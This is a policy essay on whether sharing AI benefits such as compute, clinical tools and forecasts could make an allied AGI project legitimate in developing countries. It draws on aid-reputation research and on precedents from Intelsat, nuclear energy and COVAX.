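Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but about 1% of its data-centre capacity. Brazil, which is far richer than most African countries, has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power, according to a panel in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025).

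The panel disagreed about how much this matters. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI argued that people could benefit immediately from AI on services they already use, such as WhatsApp. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, thought that people in the Global South had learned to do a lot with few resources and could do much more with better infrastructure. The moderator, Fabro Steibel of Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society, said that countries needed access to computing power but not necessarily their own supply. He proposed an alliance to buy it jointly and decide how to share it.

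With remote access, a clinic or company sends its data to computers elsewhere and pays for what it uses, as Penda does with GPT-4o. It needs no chips, no cooling and few engineers, and it gets new models as soon as the supplier releases them. But it needs a reliable connection and foreign currency, and the supplier can cut it off.

Local hardware costs more upfront and requires steady electricity, spare parts and enough users to keep the chips busy. It lets a government keep sensitive records in the country and train or adjust models for its own purposes. But owning the hardware does not let a country run a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. If Ghana had a dispute with the United States, a data centre in Accra could still run DeepSeek, but it would need OpenAI's cooperation to run GPT-4o.

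A country that wants security therefore needs both chips and downloadable models. A guaranteed share of compute would be worth more if the founders located it in the recipient's territory, and more still if they let the recipient choose what to run on it. MacAskill's design doesn't offer non-members either of these.

The sums promised so far are small. At the panel, a Canadian official announced $10 million from Canada, in collaboration with Britain, for an "equal compute network". At roughly $30,000 for a high-end chip, that would buy about 330 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Cai and Guan want each region to have at least 10,000.

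### Work gained and work at risk

Jobs are the hardest of the promised benefits to measure. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimates that generative AI could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries. The foreword to the Bank's main report puts the share of jobs that AI could automate higher, at less than a tenth in developing countries and more than a third in rich ones, presumably because it uses a broader definition.

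These are estimates of which tasks AI could do, not counts of people hired or dismissed. The risk is low in poorer countries partly because so many people there farm or run tiny businesses. The Bank warns that AI could close off a promising route into the middle class by threatening call centres and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services. In a district of Manila where most of the good jobs are in call centres, the risk could be much higher than a national average of 4.5%. AGI in Forethought's sense could also do far more kinds of work than the systems these estimates cover.

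AI creates work too, but often in other places or for other people. The Bank reports that AI-related exports and start-ups are growing in low- and middle-income countries, while demand for AI skills remains concentrated in a few advanced economies. Data centres employ many people during construction and few afterwards. Data labelling, in which people sort or describe examples for a model to learn from, employs more people, but the work can be grim and badly paid. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI contractor took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

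An AGI project could commit to a specific amount of compute in a treaty, but it could hardly guarantee how many Kenyans would find work as a result. It could instead promise to buy services from recipient countries, with minimum pay and working conditions, or to set aside money for workers whose jobs disappeared. Either promise would be easier to enforce than a general promise of jobs.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

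In June 2026, foreign users learned how quickly they could lose access to an AI model. Anthropic released its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable was widely available, but Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users because it could find weaknesses in computer systems. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the order did not specify the government's security concerns. It also said the government should act through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over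 security risks* (2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The interruption lasted 19 days. Fable had been available for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries abroad could have come to depend on it, and the damage was probably small. The same order against a model that thousands of clinics had used for years would have done far more damage.

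A contract with Anthropic would not have protected a foreign customer, because a company has to obey export controls whatever it has promised. In the earlier arithmetic, an enforceable contract raised the chance of lasting access from 60% to 80%. That increase assumes the contract binds the supplier's government as well as the supplier. A treaty could do this, at least on paper, which is one advantage an allied project might have over a private company.

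Foreign customers may also have been lucky that Americans lost access to the models too, because this gave the US government a domestic reason to settle the matter quickly. If companies became better at checking users' nationality, they could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer American voters and businesses would complain.

Later that month, Washington also limited access to OpenAI's models. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's framework for new models is voluntary only in name. It adds that officials reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it. Without seeing it,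 foreign governments can hardly judge how likely they are to keep their access to new models.

The risk-intelligence firm RANE warns in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Users can also protect themselves by making it easy to change supplier. Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced with another model, and the World Bank recommends that countries buy AI from several other countries and make sure the parts are interchangeable. Being able to switch reduces the damage from a withdrawal but does not remove it. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results depend on the version of the model they tested, so a clinic that switched in a hurry would be using a system whose safety nobody had checked there.

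### What nobody asked the recipients

The table separates benefits that arrived from one that donors have only announced, and adds who could stop each of them.

| Benefit | Status | Measured effect | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Nairobi | Delivered in 16 clinics | Better notes; no significant change in treatment failure | Penda, OpenAI or the US government, though Penda could switch models |
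| Monsoon forecasts in India | Delivered to 38 million farmers | More accurate forecasts; 31–52% of farmers surveyed in two states adjusted their plans | The Indian government |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Delivered, withdrawn after three days, access restored from 1 July | None measured in developing countries | Anthropic or the US government |
| "Equal compute network" | Announced in June 2025, with $10 million | None at the time of the announcement | The donors |

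None of these studies asked the people who benefited whether the provider had any right to govern AI. The Penda trial surveyed 826 patients on how well the officer communicated, how thorough the consultation seemed and how satisfied they were overall. Korom and colleagues asked clinical officers whether the tool improved their care, and every user who answered said it did. The Indian call centres asked farmers about planting. A clinical officer may value GPT-4o's help and still object to OpenAI or the American government deciding what Kenya may build.

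Patients learned during the consent process that clinicians would use an AI tool, but they did not know which group they were in and never saw the tool's screen. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. If patients cannot tell whether an AI model helped with their care, better care alone is unlikely to change what they think of the model's provider. Telling them would make the source clear, but they might still not credit a foreign provider.

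Researchers could test this at little extra cost in a future trial by telling a random half of the patients who made the model and who can withdraw it, then asking all of them whether the maker should have a say over how Kenya develops AI. Clinical officers would also be worth asking, since they see the model's advice every day and would be the first to notice if it stopped.

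## Whether foreign aid wins approval for its giver

A benefit can make an AGI project legitimate only if it reaches people, they notice it and know who provided it, and they think better of the provider as a result. They must then come to believe that the provider has the right to make rules for them. The AI services now in use in Kenya and India show that benefits can reach people, but nobody asked the recipients about the later steps. Governments have given aid for decades, partly in the hope of becoming popular, so researchers have had time to study those steps.

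### Knowing who paid

In 1997, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American civilian aid until it closed in 2025, began helping to fund Smiling Sun, a network of health clinics in Bangladesh. *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters, 2015) describes an experiment in which 2,294 Bangladeshis watched a one-minute video about the clinics. About half saw the clinics' own logo at the bottom of the screen, while the others saw USAID's logo and the words "From the American People" in Bangla. Interviewers then asked where the clinics got most of their money.

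Only 24% of those who had just seen the American logo named the United States, compared with 11% of the others, and 69% said they did not know. Among people who had finished secondary school, the figure was 44%, perhaps because more of them could read the slogan. When interviewers asked near the end of the survey what the logo had been, 5% of those who had seen USAID's mentioned the agency.

Seventeen years of funding had achieved little by itself. Among people who saw only the clinics' logo, about 16% had used a clinic or had a relative or close friend who had, and only about a quarter of those knew that the United States paid for the clinics. So roughly 4% of the group both had some experience of the clinics and knew who funded them.

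K4D's *Branding and communication of development assistance*, a review for the British government, found very little rigorous evidence that branding improves opinion of the donor. The Bangladeshi researchers did find a simple way to help people identify the donor. People near the clinics could not explain the logo on the building, but they worked out where the money came from once somebody read them the slogan.

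AI services are even harder to label than buildings. Penda's patients never see the screen that advises their clinical officer, and Indian farmers received the monsoon forecasts from their own agriculture ministry.

### Separating the effect of aid from friendship and need

Even when people know who the donor is, it is hard to tell whether aid changes their opinion of it. Donors often give to friendly countries, which makes aid look more effective than it is. They may also give where they are unpopular, which makes aid look ineffective. People in poor countries may also view the donor differently from people in richer ones for reasons unrelated to aid.

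*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) dealt with this by studying the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), the main American programme against HIV. It used the severity of each country's epidemic as an instrument, meaning something that affects how much aid a country receives but should not otherwise affect its people's opinion of the donor. HIV does not spread according to diplomatic ties, so if people think better of the United States where the epidemic brought in more American money, the money is a likely cause.

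The researchers found that the programme substantially improved opinion of the United States. According to PRI (2016), an American public radio network, they used a Gallup question about approval of US leaders and found the effect between 2007 and 2010. Dartmouth (2014), Horiuchi's university, says that more than 80 developing countries received the aid, though Dietrich and colleagues say the analysis covered about 50.

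The researchers also adjusted for the change of president in 2009, but that may not have been enough. The epidemic was worst in southern and eastern Africa, where Barack Obama, whose father was Kenyan, was especially popular. If Obama raised approval of American leaders more there than elsewhere, subtracting the same amount from every country would leave some of that rise in the estimated effect of aid.

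Goldsmith and colleagues credit aid that is "targeted, sustained, effective, and visible" with improving opinion of the giver. PEPFAR had all four qualities, so its success doesn't show which of them an AGI project could do without. HIV treatment is also unusually easy to notice, since a patient who was dying recovers and then needs the drugs every day.

In the Bangladeshi experiment, who learned about the aid was randomly assigned, so friendship and need could not distort the result. Right after asking where the clinics got their money, interviewers told the group that had seen USAID's logo that the United States had given the clinics more than 4,500 million taka, about $57 million. They later asked everyone about American influence on Bangladesh, scoring a bad influence as −1, little influence as 0 and a good influence as 1. The average was 0.84 among people who had heard about the funding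 and 0.80 among the others, a small but statistically significant difference. It could not have been very large, because about 85% of the comparison group gave the most favourable answer. In a similar experiment in India, two of the same researchers found a small effect that could have been due to chance.

Wellner, Dreher and colleagues (2022), in *Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?*, studied Chinese projects, including those funded by grants and commercial loans, using Gallup interviews in 126 countries from 2006 to 2017. Gallup usually spends about four weeks interviewing in a country, and China occasionally finishes a road or a school in that time. People interviewed just after the project is finished should otherwise resemble those interviewed just before.

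Approval of China's leaders was 3 percentage points higher in the 30 days after a project was completed than in the 30 days before. The increase was 4.1 points for grants and cheap loans, and 5.7 points for projects worth at least $1 million. Promising a project or starting work on it made no clear difference on average. The 3-point estimate is based on only 20 completed projects and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the estimate for grants and cheap loans meets it.

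To estimate longer-term effects, the researchers used China's surplus production of steel and cement as an instrument. In years of surplus, China finances more construction abroad. Most of the extra projects go to places that regularly receive them, so the researchers compared changes in opinion there with changes in places that seldom receive any. A surplus might also increase Chinese trade and investment in the same places, so they checked their results against figures for both.

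By this method, each completed project raised approval of China's leaders across the recipient country by 0.21 points in the following year. China provided about 122 new projects worldwide in a typical year, or roughly one for each country in the study. A typical country's approval of China would therefore rise by only about 0.2 points a year.

Zhao, an economist at Renmin University of China, reports that China's Belt and Road Initiative had a much larger effect, raising net approval of China's leadership in the countries concerned by more than 15 points. Net approval is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, so someone who switches from disapproving to approving counts twice. The initiative is also a whole foreign economic policy, so it should have a larger effect than one bridge.

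### Near the project and across the country

Blair, Marty and Roessler's *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2021) seems to contradict this. It covers 38 African countries and finds that Chinese aid did not increase support for China among the people it was meant to benefit, and may have reduced it. American aid appeared to increase support for the United States. Chinese aid also increased support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers.

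Their method compares people near projects with people elsewhere, before and after the work begins. Donors tend to choose friendly places, and the method deals with this because places about to receive a project were probably chosen for similar reasons to those that already have one. But it can miss a change in opinion that affects the whole country. Suppose television coverage of a new railway makes everyone in Kenya like China a little more, while people beside the track also suffer noise and dust. The local comparison would make it look as if the railway had damaged China's reputation, even if the neighbours liked China more than before.

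Wellner and colleagues measured national and local effects separately, along with people's opinions of their own government. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after one Chinese project was completed.

| When and where | Approval of China's leaders | Approval of own government |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days, whole country | +3.0 | No clear change |
| Within 30 days, province with the project | No clear difference from the rest of the country | +11.6 |
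| Following year, whole country | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Following year, province with the project, relative to the country as a whole | −7.2 | +9.9 |

Both studies therefore find that Chinese projects do little for China's reputation among people who live near them. But the size of the local loss is hard to believe, since it implies that opinion of China would fall by about 14 points in a province where it finished two projects in a year. The result also loses statistical significance when the researchers count money instead of projects, or only whether a province received any project.

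Disappointment may explain part of the local loss. Wellner and colleagues found that the promise of a project raised approval of China by 15 points more in the chosen province than elsewhere, although this rests on just nine projects. If approval was only 5 points above its starting level once the project was finished, a comparison of places with finished and promised projects would show a fall of 10 points, even though the aid had improved China's reputation. An AGI project could face the same problem if it announced a national health service years before the service worked.

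Some of the disagreement about whether aid makes China popular may arise because studies use different survey questions. In the Gallup data, the correlation between approving of China's leaders and having a good opinion of China as a nation is only 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match).

The type of project probably matters too. Construction brings noise, pollution and opportunities for corruption, and failures are very public. In the winter of 2018, a power plant in Kyrgyzstan financed by a Chinese state bank broke down and left residents without heating. Investigators found evidence of embezzlement, and the prime minister lost office. A data centre is more like that power plant than an HIV clinic, because it shares its neighbours' electricity and employs few of them. But the clearest evidence on health comes from American aid and the clearest evidence on construction from Chinese aid, so we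 cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the sector and how much to the donor.

Aid sometimes improves opinion more locally than nationally. After the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, people closer to the fault line, who had seen more foreign relief workers, had more positive attitudes towards foreigners. Yet CNAS (2009), an American think tank, reported in congressional testimony that 15% of Pakistanis had a favourable opinion of the United States a year after the relief effort, fewer than in the years just before it. Relief workers had evidently impressed the people they met, but most Pakistanis never met one and had other reasons to judge the United States.

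The effect of aid also depends on what people already think of the giver. Wellner and colleagues estimate that in countries where China was already unpopular, every 42 additional Chinese projects worldwide lowered approval of China by a point. In Africa, every 51 raised it by a point. These estimates are less reliable than the national ones because the worldwide total is the same for every country in a given year, so anything else that changed that year could distort them. Still, the pattern is plausible, and Indians likewise judged hypothetical climate transfers partly by who was offering them. Benefits from an American-led project might please people who already like the United States but confirm the suspicions of those who don't.

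### Why the host government gets the credit

The right-hand column of the table shows that people living near a Chinese project gave most of the credit to their own government, which is a concern for any donor hoping that aid will make it popular. They had some reason to, since their officials may have lobbied for the project, chosen the site and opened the building.

Officials may also get credit they have not earned. Dietrich and colleagues describe a field experiment by Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak on toilet subsidies in rural Bangladesh. Support for local politicians rose when the subsidies arrived, then fell back to its earlier level once villagers learned that a charity had provided the money and the politicians had played no part.

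Telling people about a foreign donor doesn't always take credit away from their government. In the Smiling Sun experiment, people who learned of the American funding had more confidence in local government, especially if they had some experience of the clinics. They may have thought their council had done well to attract the money. Blair and Roessler, in *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy*, similarly found little sign that aid weakens the legitimacy of African states, and some signs that it strengthens it.

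To get its share of the credit, an AGI project would have to tell people plainly, in their own language, who supplied the service. A nurse could do this in one sentence, and a text message to a farmer could name the project. The founders would do better to keep working services running for years and publicise those than to promise new ones. They would also have to decide whose name to use. Wellner and colleagues point out that governments often give aid directly rather than through international bodies because they want their own flag on it. If nine countries ran the project together, people in Malawi might credit its services to the United States or to nobody.

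This conflicts with what many recipients want. If an Indian company ran the service under Indian auditors, India would have more control and patients would have less reason to think of the service as foreign. The founders might therefore have to give up patients' gratitude to offer a benefit that governments would value more.

The allies could still gain from a host government's popularity, because a minister who wins votes with a new health service has a reason to keep the agreement that supplies it. But this is cooperation for a reward, which Hurd distinguishes from a belief in the project's authority. Helping a host government could also make enemies of its opponents. Good Authority's *Ending US foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs*, a review by political scientists, mentions evidence that American aid to undemocratic governments may worsen their opponents' view of the United States.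 If those opponents later came to power, they might resent the allies for having helped to keep them out.

### The aid cuts of 2025

In March 2025, the US government said it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, or about 5,200 contracts, according to Trends Research's *USAID Defunding* (2025). No published study appears to have isolated the effect of these cuts on opinion of the United States. Such a study could test whether people resent losing a benefit more than they appreciated having it.

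In spring 2026, Pew Research Center asked people in 16 countries how the end of most American humanitarian aid would affect their own country. Many expected harm. Many others were unsure, which suggests that a good number had never known what the United States was paying for. Pew did not ask about blame, and people can expect harm without blaming the donor.

Politis' *A Year After USAID's Closure, Americans Still Back Foreign Aid* describes a study in *Science* which found that, after the cuts, protests and riots rose by 10% and the likelihood of conflict by 6.5% in regions that had received USAID support. Protesters might have been angry with Washington, with their own government or about the price of food, so these figures are weak evidence about the reputation of the United States.

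The closest evidence on how losing aid compares with gaining it comes from Willrich's thesis on aid and newspaper coverage. For every 1% of national income that a country lost in American aid, its newspapers' sentiment score towards the United States fell by 0.05, and cuts had a stronger effect than increases. However, where opinion of the United States was already low, coverage became more favourable as aid fell. Willrich uses these results to warn about the 2025 cuts but does not measure the effect of those cuts. Newspapers also reflect the views of editors and owners as well as readers.

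The effects of the cuts would be difficult to separate from those of other events in 2025. The same administration raised tariffs on most of the world that April, so a fall in its popularity in Lesotho could have had either cause. Researchers would need to compare countries that faced similar tariffs but depended on American aid to different degrees.

If losses do weigh more than gains, the founders of an AGI project who withdrew benefits could end up less popular than if they had offered nothing. A patient who never knew that the United States paid for a clinic may find out when it closes. In the earlier arithmetic, withdrawal harmed the recipient, but resentment would harm the founders too. That gives them a selfish reason to promise only what they can deliver, and to accept rules that stop a later government from breaking those promises.

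### Liking a donor and accepting its authority

Most of this research measures only approval, and a Zambian who approves of American leaders because of HIV treatment has not agreed that they may decide who builds AGI. The Bangladeshi experiment is unusual because it also measured opinions on matters where a grateful country might defer to its donor.

Bangladesh often sends soldiers on UN peacekeeping missions, where foreign officers command them. Dietrich and colleagues asked people which of nine countries should provide the commanders. Among those who named a country, 3% of people who had not heard about the clinic funding chose the United States, compared with 2% of people who had. More than half of all those who named a country chose Malaysia. Hearing about the funding also did not persuade people that Bangladesh should concentrate on trade with the United States. Of those who had heard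 about it, 17% were in favour, compared with 16% of those who had not.

The same news clearly affected who people thought should fund the clinics in future. Among those with a preference, 65% of people who had heard about the American money chose the United States, compared with 52% of the others. Some may have been repeating what the interviewer had told them. Any credit the United States earned for funding clinics did not extend to commanding soldiers.

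That is discouraging for a project that hopes to win authority over a powerful technology by supplying health services. About 85% of Bangladeshis in the comparison group thought the United States was a good influence on their country, yet hardly any of them wanted it to command their troops. They could name only one country, so those who chose Malaysia may still have considered an American commander legitimate. A single video and a few sentences may also be a poor substitute for years of good care. But of the main aid studies, only this one tested whether gratitude leads people to trust a donor with power, and it found no sign that it does.

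Researchers have measured acceptance of authority more directly when studying recipient governments. In the Bangladeshi survey, they asked whether the tax department "has the right to make people pay taxes". Someone can accept that right while hating the tax. They asked no such question about the United States. The equivalent question for an AGI project would be whether it has the right to stop Bangladesh from training its own frontier models.

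Popularity could still help the founders get agreements signed. Goldsmith and Horiuchi report in *Doing well by doing good*, an article for general readers, that a good reputation abroad helps the United States when it seeks cooperation on an issue that matters to the foreign public. Few Indians or Kenyans have heard much about AI now, so goodwill towards the United States might have little effect on what their governments do about it. If AGI began to replace their jobs, they would care a great deal, but they might then judge the project by the lost jobs rather than by its clinics.

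## Satellites, nuclear energy and vaccines: earlier bargains over votes and benefits

History is a better guide than aid research to what governments demand after years of receiving something useful from an organisation that others control, because aid research mostly measures how much people like the donor. Satellite communications, nuclear energy and Covid-19 vaccines are useful cases because a few countries controlled most of the supply, nearly everyone wanted it, and recipient countries often had little say over the benefits.

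### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted to use that lead against the Soviet Union. According to Forethought, American officials hoped satellite links would keep developing countries from turning communist and loosen their ties to former colonial powers. But the officials left those countries out of the first negotiations because they thought a small group would agree faster and expected developing countries to accept American terms later without much trouble.

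The founders, mostly industrialised countries, signed interim agreements in 1964. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 61% of the votes. All later members together could hold no more than 17%, which kept the American share above half. (Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, probably a slip, since it could then have fallen below half.) Some important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States needed some European support, but it never needed the support of a developing country. An American company, Comsat, managed the system.

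The benefits were much more widely available. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent. A member could build its own earth station, use Intelsat's inventions and technical data free of charge, and earn a return on the capital it put in.

The newcomers asked for more influence as Intelsat's network grew, so good service had not made their governments indifferent to votes. Small countries kept pressing for more than token membership, and Intelsat's governing committee responded by giving each of them at least 0.05% of the investment, even if they would hardly use the satellites. Almost every member asked for a larger share at some point.

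The interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had some 69 members by then, up from 18 or 19 founders, and that its members wanted a more international organisation. The 50 or so newcomers averaged at most a third of a percent of the votes each. When the conference opened in Washington in 1969, Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria held four of the seven places in the group that drew up the agenda on structure and voting, according to the *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

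The permanent terms, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. They gave each state one vote in an Assembly of Parties. The Assembly could amend the treaty, hear members' complaints and check whether the rules on access and prices discriminated against anyone, but on general policy it could only make recommendations. A Board of Governors ran the organisation. Its votes were still weighted by use, though no governor could cast more than 40%. Small investors could pool their shares to get a seat, and a few regional groups of at least five members could each have one regardless of investment.

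The Board could take a major decision with the support of governors holding two-thirds of the weighted votes, or of all but three governors regardless of their shares. The smaller members could therefore outvote the United States if they were nearly unanimous. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", with its American majority, is closer to the 1964 terms.

Intelsat's service and its members' demands for a say both grew in its first decade, but that doesn't prove that the service caused the demands. The conference was due anyway, and it gave every member an occasion to ask for something. Europeans also led much of the opposition to American control, partly because they wanted more of the contracts for their own companies. A larger share brought a larger return on investment as well as more votes, so a government that asked for a larger share may not have cared much about the votes.

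Some countries and territories seem to have been content to use Intelsat's satellites without a vote. By the mid-1980s Intelsat had 109 members but served about 175 countries and territories, directly or indirectly. Many of the non-members were colonies or dependencies that could not have joined, but independent states could also use the satellites without a vote. They paid the same rates as members for the same kind of use and could send complaints through the Board. This is the closest historical example of the benefit-only offer, and it caused little protest.

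However, Intelsat asked its members for much less in return than an AGI project would. The interim agreements had disallowed regional systems, but after 1973 a member could build one if it first consulted the Assembly, which could only recommend against it. Indonesia launched its own satellite in 1976, and the Arab states later set up a regional network. A government that disliked Intelsat's decisions could start to leave without giving up satellites, whereas under MacAskill's design governments would be asked to give up frontier training.

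Intelsat's equal prices helped poor countries but made the organisation less useful to rich ones. When competitors forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, the rule against discrimination meant poor countries paid less too. Forethought gives this as one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, which its members privatised in 2001. Another was the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less need to win over developing countries with satellites.

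### Nuclear energy

Developing countries had a real say in the main international body for nuclear energy, but the countries that sold the technology made their most important decisions outside it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. India and Brazil helped negotiate its founding statute. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, and each of the 35 countries now on the Board of Governors has one vote there. Some Board seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced country in any region that would otherwise have no such seat. India has sat on the Board from the beginning because of this rule.

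The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, added a promise of benefits. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. During the negotiations, Mexico had asked that advanced countries be obliged to contribute to nuclear development elsewhere. Under the softer final text, countries "in a position to do so" are to cooperate, with due consideration for developing areas. Article IV does not specify a quantity, price or supplier, and it provides no court where a country could claim its share.

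Much of the help came through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains scientists and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and finding groundwater. In the 1990s, the agency helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation. These services are valuable, but rich countries pay for most of them through voluntary contributions, while all members must pay towards inspections. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades. They want funding for technical cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable", so that it depends less on donors' choices.

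The larger quarrel was over reactors and fuel. In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main suppliers responded by meeting privately in London from 1975. They agreed to attach stricter conditions to their exports and to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, either of which can produce material for a bomb. These suppliers became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had no developing countries among its founders, and buyers learned the rules only after the suppliers had settled them.

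The United States went further in 1978 with a law requiring most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, even if they had already signed contracts on easier terms. India had built its Tarapur power station relying on an American promise to supply fuel for 30 years. It refused the new condition, American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, and France became the supplier.

Developing countries objected to the restrictions and to suppliers imposing them unilaterally. Members of the treaty argued that they had already accepted inspections in exchange for technology, and that suppliers were now adding conditions. They asked for agreed rules that would make supply dependable. The IAEA set up a committee on the subject in 1980, where suppliers and buyers negotiated until 1987 without agreeing on principles. A United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation also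 failed in 1987.

The suppliers had good reason to be careful, since India had just shown that a civilian reactor could serve a weapons programme. An AGI project's founders would face the same problem, because a model that can design medicines may also help to design pathogens. But nuclear suppliers and buyers also disagreed about who had the right to tighten the rules. Seats on the IAEA's Board did little to help buyers, because the Board did not control what the United States or France exported.

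The resentment varied by country. Argentina, Brazil and India had the engineers to use the restricted technology, and all three developed some of it themselves. Poorer countries had more reason to care about the budget for technical cooperation. A government's view of a suppliers' club may also depend a good deal on whether it can join. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1990s, after they had accepted inspections of all their facilities and had technology of their own to sell.

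Resentment did not lead to mass withdrawal either. Nearly every developing country joined the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members value the treaty for limiting their neighbours' weapons, so their continued membership is not evidence that they were satisfied with Article IV.

### COVAX

COVAX, a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines in bulk and distribute them fairly, promised a benefit to almost the whole world but gave the poorer recipients very little say. The World Health Organization (WHO) set it up in April 2020 with Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. UNICEF handled much of the delivery. Richer countries would pay for their doses, and 92 poorer economies would receive them free. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate a fifth of each participating country's population.

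COVAX started without cash reserves, so it was slow to sign contracts, while rich countries bought doses directly from manufacturers. In spring 2021, during a severe wave of infections, the Indian government stopped exports from the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's most important supplier. COVAX cut its target for the year to 930 million doses, according to Health Policy Watch.

COVAX delivered 910 million vaccine doses. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* (Gorodensky, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) reports that 60% of these came through dose sharing, in which countries passed on vaccines they had bought for themselves. A scheme for buying vaccines together had come to depend largely on donations, and recipients had to take doses when donors could spare them.

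COVAX still did much good. Gavi (2023) reports that by the time it closed, it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies, including 74% of all doses received by low-income countries. In the 92 economies eligible for free doses, 57% of people had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide, and COVAX's partners estimate that the programme prevented at least 2.7 million deaths there. But large deliveries did not begin until the third quarter of 2021, which left many people in poor countries unprotected during some of the worst waves.

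Recipients had little influence on the design. Nunes, Mckee and colleagues (2025) found in *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’* that poorer countries and civil society groups began asking for a role in May 2020 but did not enter the governance structure until October. By then the organisers had replaced a plan to allocate vaccines by need with one that treated rich and poor countries differently, partly to persuade rich countries to join.

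The seats recipients eventually got were mostly advisory. Countries receiving free doses had their own group, which could advise the office running COVAX, and its leaders joined a body that supported decision-making. Final responsibility lay with Gavi's board, where recipient governments held five of the 28 seats. *Voluntariness or legal obligation* reports that 81% of the government representatives involved in COVAX's governance came from countries that paid for their own doses. Gorodensky and colleagues add that COVAX published little about how it made decisions, including the formula for allocating vaccines. Recipients therefore could not easily check how others were deciding for them.

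A Kenyan researcher told Nunes and colleagues that African countries were "passive recipients of what became available", which made it impossible to plan vaccinations. The researcher was objecting to both a lack of influence and an unreliable supply. Nunes and colleagues say that this exclusion led to the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, through which African Union members bought vaccines together. But fear of a shortage could explain the trust equally well, since a country that expects too few doses will look for another supplier whether or not it has a say in decisions.

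Only three of the 23 people Nunes and colleagues interviewed were based in a developing country, and only three of the 20 people Gorodensky and colleagues interviewed were in Africa or South America. These studies are good evidence of how COVAX worked, but weak evidence of what recipient governments thought. Neither team questioned people who received the vaccines.

With more seats, recipients might have improved some decisions, for example by pressing COVAX to rely less on one manufacturer or to publish delivery dates that health ministries could plan around. But no vote inside COVAX could have overturned India's export ban or cancelled the contracts that rich countries had already signed. Developing countries needed a claim on production to be sure of vaccines in the next pandemic.

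### A claim on a fifth of production

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would create such a claim. A fixed share of production had been one of developing countries' main requests, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), applies to manufacturers that take part in a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. In a pandemic, each manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it was producing against the disease, donating at least 10% of its production and reserving the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

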